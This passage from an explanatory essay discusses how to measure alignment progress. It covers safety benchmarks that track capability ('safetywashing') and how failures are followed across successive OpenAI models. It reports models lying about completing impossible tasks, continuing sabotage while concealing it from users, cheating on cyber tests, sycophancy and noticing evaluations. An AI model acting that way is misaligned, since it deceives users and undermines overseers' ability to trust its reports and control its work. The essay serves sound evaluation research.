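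But that premium could double because customers gave their agents twice as much work, even if the agents behaved as before. It could fall because the insurer excluded the worst accidents from the policy. Claims would also include damage from ordinary mistakes and from criminals who hijacked an agent. And an insurer sets premiums partly from past claims, which are a poor guide if customers now use a different model.

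### When safety scores follow capability

A more capable model may get a better safety score for reasons that have little to do with its aims. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 12 general benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the combination that best captured the differences between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores meaning safer behaviour, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the same order, and −100 percent the reverse order.

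| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at an average of 67.5 percent, so ETHICS behaved much like another capability test. A company could train a larger model, get a higher ETHICS score and advertise it as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They note that performance and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computing. For example, people don't assume that a faster router is harder to break into.

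An improvement in alignment can be real even if it correlates strongly with capability. If a more capable agent better understands which files its owner wants to keep, it will delete fewer backups by mistake, and the owner benefits. But someone forecasting how long alignment research will take needs to know whether the improvement required separate work or came with a larger model. Better understanding may also do little for a model with the wrong aims, which could know what its owner wants and still not do it.

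The negative correlations come from benchmarks that test what models tend to do rather than what they know. In that sample, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between knowledge and behaviour may explain the pattern, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation.

Their models date from 2024 and earlier, so the exact correlations may no longer hold. AISI analysed later data from a public attack competition and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness, which suggests that resistance to jailbreaks mostly doesn't follow capability. AISI and Davies both attribute most of the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences. Attack time therefore largely avoids this confound, though it still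 measures resistance to users.

Greater capability can also make a model's behaviour look worse. OpenAI found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour were more common in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, mostly because Sol was more persistent. An agent that keeps working for five hours has more opportunity to cheat than one that gives up after ten minutes, because it may run out of permitted approaches and try a forbidden one. Comparing models of similar capability would help to separate these effects, but a developer's new flagship model is usually more capable than its last.

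### Following failures from one model to the next

Between April and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed a GPT-6.1 model called Terra and an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October. Searchers took at least 2.6 years to report half of the known flaws in one version of OpenBSD. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release and replace about a dozen flagship models in that time.

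Ozment and Schechter could study whether OpenBSD's flaws were running out because most of its old code was still in use years later. A retrained model has no equivalent of an untouched line of code, but researchers could audit the same downloadable model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, for ten years and see whether they found fewer new faults over time. That would show whether that model's faults were running out, but not whether developers were making better models.

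Another option is to track types of failure across models. The rates below come from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Apollo Research ran the coding test, and AISI ran the other two.

| Failure | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about having finished an impossible coding task | 10% | 7% | 29% | – |
| Continuing sabotage that was already under way | – | 2% | 1% | 1% |
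| Attempting to cheat in cyber tests | – | – | 15% | 12% |

The rows do not all change in the same direction, as one would expect if these are separate problems. The jump in lying comes from a single task, and Apollo saw no deception by GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour. Anyone combining the three rows into one alignment score would have to decide how many cases of cheating are as bad as one case of sabotage.

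Even rates for the same failure aren't fully comparable. AISI could read all of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, but not that of the earlier models. In 76 percent of the cases where Sol continued the sabotage, it discussed this in its reasoning and didn't tell the user. AISI may have missed similar cases in GPT-5.5, so Sol may have improved on it even though the measured rate stayed at 1 percent. Measures also change between system cards. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested 22.1 percent of the time in one card, but the next card gave 43 percent for a checkpoint of the same model.

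OpenAI already tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. Developers could do the same for faults in a model's aims by keeping a test for every confirmed failure and running it on each new model. This would show whether old failures came back, as cross-site scripting flaws do in software. But developers could also train models to pass these tests, so passing more of them wouldn't show that new kinds of failure had become rarer.

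To find that out, auditors would also need to look for new types of failure with about the same effort and tools each time. If 1,000 hours of auditing found 12 new types in one flagship model, seven in the next and three in the one after, while the old types stayed fixed, that would be good evidence of progress, unless the models had also become better at hiding their failures. Auditors could check for this by planting a few faults in a copy of each model and seeing whether they still found as many.
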